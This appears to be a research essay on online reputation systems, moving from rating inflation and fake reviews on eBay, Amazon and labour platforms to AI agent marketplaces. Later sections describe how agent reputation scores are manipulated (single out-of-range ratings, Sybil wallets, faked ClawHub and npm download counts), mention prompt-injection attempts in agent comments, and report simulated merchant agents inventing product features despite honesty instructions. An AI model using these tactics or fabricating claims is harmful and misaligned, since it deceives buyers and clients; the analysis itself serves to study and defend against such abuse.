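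After this change, employers' scores began to rise, while the wording of their reviews hardly changed. The scores shouldn't have risen if employers had feared only retaliation. The effect was small. On a ten-point scale, the gap between actual scores and those predicted from the wording grew by about 0.07 points immediately and by another 0.01 points per month. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge that freelancers may have started asking for good private scores once those scores mattered.

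They describe the choice with a simple model in which an employer who has received bad work leaves a good rating if:

benefit of telling the truth ≤ share of the harm the employer feels × pay the freelancer would lose

Suppose that good and bad freelancers are equally common, and that good ones succeed 95% of the time and bad ones 80%. If all employers are honest, a bad rating lowers a freelancer's pay for the next job by about 5% of the value of a successful job. An employer who is bothered by that loss a third as much as the freelancer is will be honest only if telling the truth is worth more to them than 1.7% of a successful job's value. Someone reviewing a film or a mass-produced gadget feels almost none of the harm, which may be why product ratings are more spread out than ratings of people.

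Filippas and colleagues explain the continuing rise in ratings as a spiral in which bad ratings become rarer, so even a slightly bad one does more harm and employers avoid giving it. Their formal model doesn't fully capture this because it has only two possible ratings. In the example above, if four in five dissatisfied employers lie, the loss from a bad rating falls slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%, because a good rating is now worth less. The spiral can occur only on a scale with several levels, where four stars can change from a good rating to a bad one.

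Many dissatisfied buyers don't complain, so a percentage based only on ratings leaves them out. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis examined this on eBay. Filippas and colleagues report that the median seller there had 100% positive ratings and that even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%.

To illustrate how many bad sales could go unreported, Resnick and Zeckhauser suppose that 10% of honest sales disappoint the buyer. Only 0.3% of all sales received a negative rating, so about 3% of disappointed buyers would have complained, while about 57% of satisfied buyers would have left praise. At those rates, a seller who cheated half their customers would still have about 95% positive ratings.

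### How leniency hides bad agents

Leniency makes good and bad agents look more alike. Suppose good agents succeed 95% of the time and bad ones 80%, but clients report four in five failures as successes. Good agents then appear to succeed 99% of the time and bad ones 96%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3, and the number of outcomes needed to tell the agents apart with 5% error rates rises from about 46 to about 260.

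| Share of failures that clients report | Ratings needed, 95% against 80% | Ratings needed, 95% against 93% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 1,500 |
| Half | 100 | 3,100 |
| One in five | 260 | 8,000 |
| One in twenty | 1,070 | 32,100 |

The number of ratings needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of failures that clients report. Halving that share halves the gap between good and bad agents' average ratings, which alone would quadruple the number needed. The number only roughly doubles because ratings also vary less when nearly all of them are positive. With 260 ratings per agent, the best rule is to flag any agent with six or more reported failures. This wrongly flags 4.8% of good agents and misses 5.0% of bad ones.

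A client who knows how lenient raters are can correct for it by adjusting the threshold and waiting for more ratings. That doesn't work if some agents have more lenient clients than others. A good agent whose clients report every failure appears to succeed 95% of the time, while a bad agent whose clients report only one failure in five appears to succeed 96%. The bad agent therefore ranks higher, and more ratings only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

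When leniency is uniform, heavier penalties for reported failures can preserve deterrence, as they can when ratings are missing. But if clients report only a fifth of failures, they have to react five times as strongly to each bad rating.

### Remedies that platforms have tried

Platforms first tried to prevent retaliation. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, and the quality of trade on the site improved afterwards. In July 2014 Airbnb began revealing hosts' and guests' reviews at the same time. In an experiment that Filippas and colleagues cite, this change reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%.

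Hiding who gave a rating didn't stop rating inflation on the labour market either. Both remedies protect the rater, but a low rating still harms the seller just as much. That harm is unavoidable if clients use ratings to avoid bad sellers. A platform could keep some ratings private and use them only for its own checks, but employers may become more lenient if they learn that a private rating can get a freelancer removed.

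Another remedy is to change what the rating levels mean. One labour platform randomly varied the answer choices on its feedback form. When the choices were specific phrases, most of them favourable, far fewer freelancers received the top rating than on a numerical scale. Such wording lets an employer call a freelancer good without calling them the best possible. But new labels may lose their meaning as the old ones did, and Filippas and colleagues expect extra levels or categories to help only temporarily.

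A quota prevents inflation by capping the share of top ratings. The US Army, for example, lets senior officers give a "most qualified" rating to no more than half of the officers they assess. Quotas are harder to apply in a marketplace, where a customer judges one seller at a time and may never hire another. A company that uses many agents could apply a quota more easily, by ranking the agents that did similar jobs in the same month.

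Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all the seller's sales, instead of by the number of ratings, so that sales without a rating lower the score. For the eBay sales from 1999, this measure gives an average of 51% instead of 99%, which leaves far more room for differences between sellers. In a randomised experiment, eBay used the measure to move better sellers up in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site.

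This measure's accuracy depends on how reliably satisfied customers leave ratings. If they always do, the good and bad agents from the earlier example get positive ratings on 95% and 80% of jobs, so 46 jobs are enough to tell them apart even if nobody complains. If only half of satisfied customers leave ratings, the figures fall to 47.5% and 40%, and telling the agents apart takes about 470 jobs. The measure also penalises a good seller whose customers are busy or forgetful.

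Platforms can also pay for ratings. Airbnb tried offering guests an incentive to review properties that had no reviews, but the benefits were too small to justify the cost. Customers can still be honest if they are paid whatever rating they give, but many sellers on Amazon pay only for five-star ratings.

### How sellers buy reviews on Amazon

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) observed the trade in fake reviews directly. Sellers advertised their products in private Facebook groups, and reviewers bought them on Amazon, posted five-star reviews and received refunds through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid reviewers an extra $6.24 on average. In 2020, they found about 23 such groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members and 568 review requests per group.

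These reviews are hard to recognise because they come from real customers. Amazon marks them as verified purchases, and sellers ask the customers to wait about ten days after the purchase and to write long reviews with photos. Proof of payment alone therefore doesn't show that a rating is honest.

Sherry He and colleagues had research assistants identify about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were buying reviews between October 2019 and June 2020. Most of the products weren't new or badly rated. Only 94 had been listed for less than a month, and the average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Reviews bought earlier may have raised some of those ratings.

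After a seller began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average rating of new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. The product's sales stayed higher for more than a month but dropped once the seller stopped buying reviews.

Sales might have risen for other reasons, such as advertising. To check this, He and colleagues used a short period when Amazon deleted many reviews. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions behaved like other buyers of fake reviews but didn't get the same boost in ratings. Comparing the two groups showed that the manipulation itself increased sales.

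After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. The one-star reviews also focused more on poor quality than other reviews did. These results suggest that fake reviews hurt customers, although in economic theory they could help if good new products used them to get noticed. Part of the rise in one-star reviews may reflect disappointment, since fake praise had raised buyers' expectations, but that also suggests that the praise misled them.

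### What a fake review costs

Buying a review can pay off after very few extra sales. Suppose a gadget sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the reviewer's payment, so the review costs the seller the product itself plus sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. With the average rates that He and colleagues use, and a commission of 8%, that is:

15 + 25 × (0.066 + 0.029 + 0.08) = $19.37

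A genuine sale earns the seller 25 − 15 − 2 = $8, so the review pays for itself if it leads to 2.4 additional sales. If the gadget costs $20 to make, a genuine sale earns only $3, and the review has to lead to 8.1 additional sales. At a given price, the incentive to buy fake reviews is therefore strongest for sellers who save money by making lower-quality products.

By the same calculation, sellers on Amazon are unlikely to buy bad reviews for competitors. They would have to pay the full price of the competitor's product, and the sales the competitor lost would be spread across many other sellers. Sites that accept reviews without a purchase don't have this protection. Dina Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on Expedia, where only customers can post, with those on TripAdvisor, where anyone can, and found patterns consistent with manipulation.

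Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied restaurant reviews on Yelp. Their proxy for fake reviews was the set that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. According to He and colleagues' summary, these were more common for restaurants that had low ratings, were independent, or had more close competitors. The products in the Amazon study had above-average ratings, so a low rating isn't a reliable sign that a seller is buying reviews. The two studies also measure different things, since Yelp's filter can miss convincing fakes and remove honest reviews.

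### Deletion and legal bans

Amazon eventually removed about half of all reviews of the products in the study by He and colleagues. The deletions seemed well targeted, but on average they came more than 100 days after the review. By then, most sellers had finished their campaigns and profited from the extra sales. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. Facebook also deleted groups occasionally, but new ones quickly replaced them.

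Enforcement agencies also took action against fake reviews. In February 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent shopping site, against a company that sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into misleading online reviews in May 2020. An FTC rule that explicitly bans buying and selling fake reviews took effect in October 2024, followed by an explicit British ban in April 2025.

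A ban can raise the expected cost of a fake review well above $19, but only for sellers an agency can identify and reach. Where anyone can register under a pseudonym, the agency first has to find out who is behind the account.

### Leaving and starting over

Early eBay let users change their pseudonym at any time, but their ratings carried over. To escape those ratings, a user had to register again with a new email address, which was free and easy to get. Resnick and Zeckhauser report that eBay gradually made this harder, for example by requiring a credit card from people who registered with certain free email addresses. eBay might then notice if the same card was used again.

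A seller who starts over under a new identity loses an established reputation. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured the value of that reputation in *The value of reputation on eBay*. An established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his usual identity and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual identity.

A seller of $100 items who switched to a new identity would therefore lose about $8 per sale until it had built up a reputation. If the seller could keep one buyer's $100 without delivering, the fraud would be profitable unless rebuilding a reputation took more than about 12 sales. These figures come from a single dealer in a small market, and buyers may have reacted to other aspects of the established identity. They still suggest that the penalty for newcomers on eBay was enough to discourage small frauds but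 not large ones.

Resnick and colleagues also compared relatively new sellers with and without complaints and found that one or two negative ratings did not affect what buyers would pay. Such sellers had little reason to change their identity, but the ratings also gave them little reason to behave well.

Established sellers may have more to lose. Cabral and Hortaçsu's model predicts that sellers with worse records are more likely to leave eBay. They also followed sellers' histories and found that a seller's weekly sales grew by 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived more quickly and had less effect. Part of the decline may be due to the seller's own behaviour, because a seller who has lost interest in the business might both serve customers badly and list fewer items.

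Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving. Sellers who exploit their reputation before abandoning it would produce this pattern, but so would honest sellers whose businesses are failing. The histories don't show which of the sellers who left came back under another name.

Drug markets on the dark web are an extreme case, because sellers are anonymous and a cheated buyer can't go to the police. The markets use ratings to help buyers choose sellers, and many hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. Escrow protects buyers from dishonest sellers, but neither escrow nor seller ratings protect them from whoever runs the market. In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, one of the largest of these markets, disappeared with an estimated $12 million in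 bitcoin they were holding for users.

### What carries over to AI agents

The social causes of leniency, such as awkwardness and guilt, may be weaker among AI agents, for example when a program checks a translation and submits the rating. Filippas and colleagues also expect less inflation where raters judge products instead of people. But many agents will work for small businesses whose human clients know the owner, and those clients have the same reasons to be lenient as employers on the labour market. An operator could also tell its agent to give only good ratings, to avoid disputes with suppliers.

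Retaliation for bad ratings doesn't require anger, so it could also happen in markets for AI agents. ERC-8004 publishes each rating with the blockchain address that submitted it, so a provider's software could automatically refuse clients who have complained, or charge them more. Delaying publication until several ratings have arrived would make this harder, but the standard's open registry has no such delay.

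Missing ratings should be easier to fix. An agent can rate every job with almost no effort, whereas eBay's buyers left ratings only about half the time. If a marketplace made rating a condition of payment, failures would no longer go unrated. The agent would still need a reliable way to judge the work, or it would report success every time.

A marketplace for agents could also detect inflation by comparing ratings with refunds, repeat purchases or independent test results, much as the private question revealed it on the labour market. If ratings rise while these measures stay the same, raters have probably become more lenient. The comparison works only as long as sellers have no reason to manipulate these measures too.

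Fake reviews are likely to be a bigger problem for agents than for gadgets. If the $25 product were a software service that cost almost nothing to provide, a review on Amazon's terms would cost $4.37 and a genuine sale would earn $23, so one extra sale would pay for about five reviews. An operator that pays its own agent loses only the network fee. Because ERC-8004 makes proof of payment optional, an operator can also damage a competitor's record as cheaply as it improves its own, as on review sites where anyone can post.

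The eBay experiment suggests that a good record can benefit an agent even if newcomers are free to enter. But an operator of AI agents can run replacement identities in parallel and let them build up records before it needs them. The prospect of starting over without a record, which discouraged eBay's sellers from abandoning their names, may therefore deter these operators much less.

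## Measurements of reputation data on deployed AI agents

Xiong and colleagues collected the public ERC-8004 registrations and ratings made on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base between the standard's launch in early 2026 and 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,300 ratings, but very little information that would help a client choose an agent.

### Most registered agents offer no service

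| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

On Ethereum, 53% of identities did not point to a file describing the agent, compared with 37% on Base. Most agents on BNB Chain had a valid file, but hardly any listed a service. A single template describing a multi-blockchain trading agent accounted for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Chain.

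Bulk registration can be innocent, because an account that registers thousands of identities may be handing them out to users instead of running thousands of agents. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

Ratings often went to agents that clients could hardly have used. Of the 34,461 rated agents, 12,625 had no file at the end of the study. Rated agents averaged only two to seven ratings each. Distinguishing a 95% success rate from an 80% one takes about 46 outcomes, so the typical record would be too short even if every rating were honest and accurate.

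### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before clients can rely on it. The plain mean of an agent's ratings failed all four.

Ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 accepts almost any number with any tag, and on Ethereum reviewers used the tag "review" for both 5-point and 100-point ratings. An agent rated 5 out of 5 by one client and 90 out of 100 by another would have a mean rating of 47.5. On Base, 732 ratings record an agent's revenue and average about 1,640, while all 2,946 ratings with the tag "trade" are zero. Filtering by tag helps only when everyone who uses a tag uses the same scale. For agents registered on several blockchains, scores on one chain did not correlate significantly with scores on another.

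A few reviewers must not be able to move the score as they please. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, an attacker can move the mean to any target t with one rating of:

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The contract accepts ratings outside the range 0 to 100, so a single rating can greatly change an agent's mean. For an agent with ten ratings averaging 70, one rating of 290 raises the mean to 90. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero. If the contract accepted only values from 0 to 100, raising the first agent's mean to 90 would take 20 ratings of 100, which would still cost only about five cents on Base.

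Reviewers can attach a proof of payment or a reference to a task as evidence that a rating came from a real interaction, but 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Chain had neither. Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that reviewers had made but not mentioned. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone a payment of the type x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other ratings aren't necessarily fake. Some agents are free, clients can pay from a different wallet, and an automated monitor can accurately report whether an agent responds.

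A reputation system deters manipulation only if manipulating it costs more than it brings in. A false rating costs only the network fee, which had a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Chain and $0.0027 on Base. One rating was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90. Agents on Base with at least one traceable payment had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a false rating there. An attacker would gain only the extra business that the rating attracts, but one extra payment of one cent would cover the fees for three false ratings on Base.

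### Flagging reviewers by who funded them

A new wallet needs some cryptocurrency for network fees before it can submit a rating. Xiong and colleagues looked up which address first sent each reviewer these funds. When reviewers' funding led back to the same address, they flagged those reviewers as likely Sybil identities. This rule flagged about 74% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Chain and 91% on Base. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated the scores.

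| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the other affected agents, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

The figures in the table come from the latest version of the study. Another version reports shares of agents with no ratings left of 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, which support the same conclusion.

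On Ethereum, the pattern fits operators promoting their own agents. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that declared a service, raising those agents' scores by a median of 15.9 points. In one group, nine reviewers with the same funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

Flagged ratings on BNB Chain mostly lowered scores, which is harder to explain as self-promotion. Twenty wallets with a common funder submitted 21,863 ratings there, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. The wallets' ratings could come from an automated rating service or from someone generating activity in the hope of a reward.

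### How many flagged reviewers are fake?

The rule may flag many honest reviewers, because two strangers can have the same first funder. Many people fund a new wallet by withdrawing money from an exchange, and an exchange can pay thousands of customers from one address. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, but they describe no exception for exchanges, which often pay out from ordinary accounts. The same problem arises if a platform creates wallets for its users and sends each one a little money for fees.

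On Base, the rule flagged 92.6% of the 770 ratings with proof of payment, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless as a sign of honesty, because reviewers can enter anything and the registry doesn't verify it.

However, 669 of these ratings cite a real blockchain payment, and at least 612 of those must be among the flagged ratings. Either the rule flags many genuine customers, or fake customers made real payments or cited other people's. We can't tell which from the payment data, because all but one of these payments went into a shared escrow contract and can't be linked to a particular agent.

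The rule can also miss fake reviewers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave a rating of 100 to ten agents. All but one then went silent. This looks like clear manipulation, but a rule that excludes contracts as funders doesn't link these wallets.

Nobody has a list of reviewers known to be genuine, so the rule's false positive rate and precision are unknown. The small number of reviewers is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on deciding who is fake. If one party controls twenty wallets that write most of a chain's ratings, those ratings reflect little more than that party's opinion, even if they are honest.

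### The designers' reply and the proposed changes

The ERC-8004 registry only makes ratings public, and leaves scoring and the defence against Sybil attacks to clients and outside services. Its designers never offered the plain mean of all ratings as a trustworthy score. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the designers and revised the paper in response to the designers' comments.

This reply is fair about the formula, since the attacks on the mean would fail if a company counted only its business partners' ratings. But most newcomers don't know any reviewers, and the services that were supposed to assess reviewers for them have hardly emerged. One project, Helixa, calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base. A service like this that relies on the registry's ratings can't tell from an unsupported rating whether a job took place, whatever formula it uses.

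Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard itself:

- The registry should define one test for whether an agent is live, and search tools should hide agents that fail it.
- Each tag should have a fixed unit and range, with one standard tag for overall quality.
- The default score should be a median or trimmed mean, with a limit on each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.
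- Each rating should refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. As a first step, the registry could count ratings with and without evidence separately.
- Influence should cost more when more is at stake, for instance through a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
- The standard should include a default Sybil filter, with limits on the influence of reviewers who share a funder.
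- Combining scores from different blockchains should wait until each chain's ratings are reliable.

A median would stop an attack that uses one extreme rating, but not one that uses many ordinary ratings. An attacker on Base can outvote 50 honest ratings with 51 false ones for about 14 cents. Requiring verified payments would help more, although an operator that pays its own agent gets the money back. Limits per funder would also reduce the influence of honest strangers who use the same exchange, and a determined attacker could avoid the limits by spreading withdrawals over several exchanges.

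### The registry since May

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended with data up to 1 September 2026, reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. The registries also held 505,567 ratings, written by only 21,872 addresses. One address wrote every rating on the Gnosis blockchain.

On BNB Chain, registrations rose from about 90,000 in mid-May to 324,450 in September. Ratings there rose by only about 180 over the same period, going by the two studies' counts. About 460,000 ratings, or nine in ten across all chains, are now on Base.

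Shen and colleagues describe two ways registrations can exceed real use. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which is consistent with people opening many wallets in the hope of free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would restrict the Avalanche pattern but not the one on BNB Chain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who also found many registrations but little activity, with most of the useful evidence concentrated on a few agents.

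### Moltbook: quality and popularity

Agents can acquire a reputation without a registry. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, each account has a karma score that reflects how popular its posts and comments are. Chard and colleagues tested whether karma is related to the quality of an agent's comments. They had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters against written criteria, which produced 14,966 ratings.

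The judge gave 73% of the agents an average above 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 10% an average below 0.35. The low-scoring agents mostly showed poor reasoning rather than malice. They scored 0.23 for reasoning but 0.73 for good faith, and the judge most often criticized them for low effort and self-promotion. It also found 18 attempts to slip instructions for other agents into a comment, and scored each one zero.

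These averages were unrelated to popularity. Their correlation was 0.02 with karma and 0.03 with upvotes. Median karma was 117 for low-scoring agents and 116 for high-scoring agents.

The noise from sampling only three comments can't by itself explain a correlation this low. Even if only a quarter of the variation in the averages reflected lasting differences between agents, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation with karma from 0.02 to 0.04. A client who picked agents from this group by karma would therefore learn almost nothing about what the judge measured. The result may not hold for less active agents, which the study left out.

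It is less clear whether the judge measured trustworthiness. Chard and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet, rate 3,306 of the comments again. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.85 and differed most on middling comments. This agreement makes it unlikely that the scores are random or a quirk of one model, but they could still be wrong if both models scored fluent writing as good reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers.

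The study also didn't measure how the agents performed in work for clients. An agent can write thoughtful comments and still translate badly or leak documents. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings would test whether the judge recognises good comments, but testing whether good comments predict reliable work would require comparing the scores with the agents' later outcomes.

### Faked downloads and rankings

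Developers and agents also use download counts as a sign of reputation when they choose software. ClawHub is a marketplace for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend agents running on the OpenClaw software. *Hijacking trust*, a report by the security company Silverfort, describes a flaw that let anyone move a skill to the top of the rankings. The marketplace had left the function that increases a skill's download count open to the public (VPN Central, *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*).

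Silverfort used the flaw to promote its own test skill. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*, an automated summary of the case, reports more than 3,900 installations and dates the fix to 17 March 2026. A month earlier, according to ClawSouls, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had used bots to make another test skill the most downloaded on ClawHub, and developers in seven countries ran it.

ClawHub could fix its counter, but fake downloads are harder to prevent where automated downloads are normal. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, security scanners and other programs routinely download new packages. Tenable's *Download pumping* measured about 158 downloads per version for test packages whose installation script changed in every new version. At that rate, a developer who publishes 100 versions gets nearly 16,000 downloads without having any users or running any bots.

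Criminals have inflated download counts on a much larger scale. According to the newsletter *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), the security company JFrog spent six months tracking two dozen malicious npm packages that together showed more than 370 million downloads. The operators had set up throwaway code repositories that did nothing but reinstall the packages in a loop. They stole about a quarter of a million euros in cryptocurrency before the packages disappeared from npm.

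Payment totals can mislead in a similar way. Shen and colleagues found that one route for x402 payments on Base handled $103,687 on 4 December 2025. At least 42% of that volume was the same money moving from wallet to wallet, starting with a payment of $9,997 that was halved at each step. Ranking agents by the money they received that day would have rewarded this circulation. A personal score such as Anduin's would resist it better.

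### Are language models lenient raters?

If agents rate one another, the quality of the ratings depends on how well language models judge work. The ratings on ERC-8004 can't show whether such raters are lenient, because there is no independent measure of how good the agents were. Many ratings on Ethereum are 100, most on BNB Chain are between 70 and 80, and those on Base have clusters at 100 and zero. Some of the zeros are answers to yes-or-no questions rather than bad reviews.

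*OSReward* (2026) ran a controlled test of how accurately AI models judge the work of agents that operate a computer, comparing their verdicts with the correct ones. The judges wrongly accepted failed work three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful work, and the ratio was about two to one even for the strongest judges. Their most common error was to accept an unfinished task as complete. These ratios depend on the share of failures in the test, but a large group of judges accepted almost everything.

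*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found an even stronger bias when models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

These errors shrink the gap between good and bad agents. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out how a judge's mistakes distort a measured success rate. If the judge accepts a share a of failures and rejects a share b of successes, then:

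measured success rate = a + (1 − a − b) × true success rate

The gap between two agents therefore shrinks to 1 − a − b times its original size. The table combines this factor with the fixed-sample formula, at 5% error rates.

| Judge | Ratings needed, 95% against 80% | Ratings needed, 95% against 93% |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 46 | 1,500 |
| Accepts 30% of failures, rejects 10% of successes | 190 | 8,800 |
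| Accepts 75% of failures, rejects 4% of successes | 660 | 30,600 |

The last row uses error rates at the limits reported in *Beyond Consensus*. The judge's leniency is only part of the reason that row requires so many ratings. If the judge never rejected good work, about 210 ratings would be enough to distinguish an agent with a 95% success rate from one with an 80% rate. Wrongly rejecting 4% of successes triples that number, because most complaints about good agents are then false.

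A judge's mistakes can make an agent look worse or better than it is. With the error rates in the middle row, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed 87% of the time, while one that succeeds half the time appears to succeed 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also cites research in which language models graded essays more strictly than humans did.

Ratings can also depend on who did the work. *AgentLens* (2026) used two model judges from different families to compare coding agents built on models from those families. In 18% of the comparisons each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the other family's agent. Half of this bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with. Both judges still preferred the same agent on average, so the bias mattered mainly in close cases. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally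 Great* (2026), a language model scored model-written feedback higher than human raters did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower.

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every AI reviewer rated research papers lower when told that the author was an AI. The penalty ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points, depending on the reviewer and on how it gave its rating. An agent's reputation score could therefore depend on whether its raters know that it is an AI.

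Some raters are also more generous than others. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents graded one another's answers, and agents that received higher grades tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.685). With only twelve agents, this pattern may not hold elsewhere, and stricter raters aren't necessarily more accurate. A registry could partly correct for these differences by comparing each rating with the rater's usual scores, if the rater has judged enough agents.

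Asking the same model for several votes adds little information beyond the first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that the votes of repeated judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 in another. With correlations that high, any number of repeated votes is worth at most about one and a half independent votes.

Checking the judges against human labels works better. *Beyond Consensus* used a small set of human-labelled examples to estimate the judges' biases, which reduced the largest error in the estimated success rate to 1.2%. A marketplace could do the same by having people re-examine a random sample of jobs. This correction makes the average more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed to tell good agents from bad ones.

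## Scoring rules tested in simulated agent markets

Researchers who simulate a market decide how good each agent is and how often raters make mistakes, so unlike in a live registry, they know which ratings are wrong. They can count the good agents that a scoring rule punishes and the bad ones it misses, but the counts depend on the mistakes they build in.

### A platform that sees only complaints

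CARP is a penalty rule from July 2026 for marketplaces in which language models act as merchants and write their own product listings. Its test markets used the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, and thirty merchants competed in each market for five rounds. The merchants often advertised features their products didn't have, even when told to be honest. In a separate test, language model buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest listing for the same product at least 80% of the time.

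The designers could check every listing against the catalogue, but the simulated platform saw only complaints. Let f be the share of a merchant's added claims that are invented. For a merchant that reaches all its potential buyers, the expected complaint rate is:

complaint rate = f × d + (1 − f) × e

Here d is the probability that a misled buyer complains, and e is the probability that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. If d is 30% and e is 5%, an honest merchant gets complaints from 5% of its buyers, and a merchant that invents half its claims gets them from 17.5%.

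CARP tolerates complaints up to a limit slightly above the rate of mistaken ones and penalises only the excess:

tolerated rate = e × (1 + margin)

penalty = base penalty × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − tolerated rate)

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and the designers derived a λ of about 3.6. The penalty for the same excess is therefore 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of zero. The increase compensates for buyers' trust in merchants with high reputations, which makes buyers less likely to complain when misled.

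Honest merchants kept 100% of their sales under CARP, 96% under the Beta score and 91% under a flat penalty. Without the tolerance band, they would have kept only 89% under CARP. CARP also scored best on a combined measure of harm to buyers and losses to honest merchants, partly because merchants invented fewer features when a reminder followed each drop in their reputation.

The advantage over the Beta score may be smaller in practice. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain, an honest merchant's Beta score settles near 0.95, and in the simulation a lower reputation directly reduces sales. But real buyers compare merchants, so if every honest merchant scored 0.95, buyers would probably treat that as normal, and honest merchants would lose few sales.

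### How much a careful liar can hide

A merchant that knows the limit can invent just enough to stay at it. Setting the complaint rate equal to the tolerated rate gives:

f × d + (1 − f) × e = e × (1 + margin)

f = margin × e / (d − e)

If the rate of mistaken complaints is 5% and the margin is one half, the limit is a complaint rate of 7.5%. A careful liar can then invent 10% of its claims without penalty if 30% of misled buyers complain, or half of its claims if 10% complain. If only 7.5% complain, it can invent all of its claims, because even a merchant that misleads every buyer stays within the limit.

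A smaller margin leaves liars less room but penalises more honest merchants, because the number of mistaken complaints varies by chance. The last column of the table gives the probability that an honest merchant with 100 sales in a round exceeds the limit.

| Margin | Tolerated complaint rate | Hidden fabrication if 30% of misled buyers complain | Hidden fabrication if 10% complain | Honest merchant over the limit |
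|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.25% | 5% | 25% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 10% | 50% | 13% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 100% | 1% |

With 20 sales in a round and a margin of one half, two mistaken complaints put a merchant over the limit, and this happens to an honest merchant in 26% of rounds. With 1,000 sales, an honest merchant almost never exceeds the limit. A tolerance band therefore protects large honest merchants much better than small ones.

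The heavier penalty for trusted merchants doesn't stop a careful liar, because it multiplies only the excess over a limit, and a careful liar stays within that limit. Trust even helps the liar. If buyers' complaints fall from 30% to 10% as its reputation grows, the share of claims it can invent without penalty rises from 10% to 50%. Finding the limit may be difficult, though. When the designers told language models to stay just inside it, the models overshot and invented 47% to 77% of their claims.

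The CARP paper also calculates the harm that remains when a perfectly rational liar exploits the band. This harm was 0.023 in the standard setting, 0.088 when misled buyers complained 30% of the time, and 0.125 when mistaken complaints rose to 20%. These figures measure harm to buyers, not the share of invented claims, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table.

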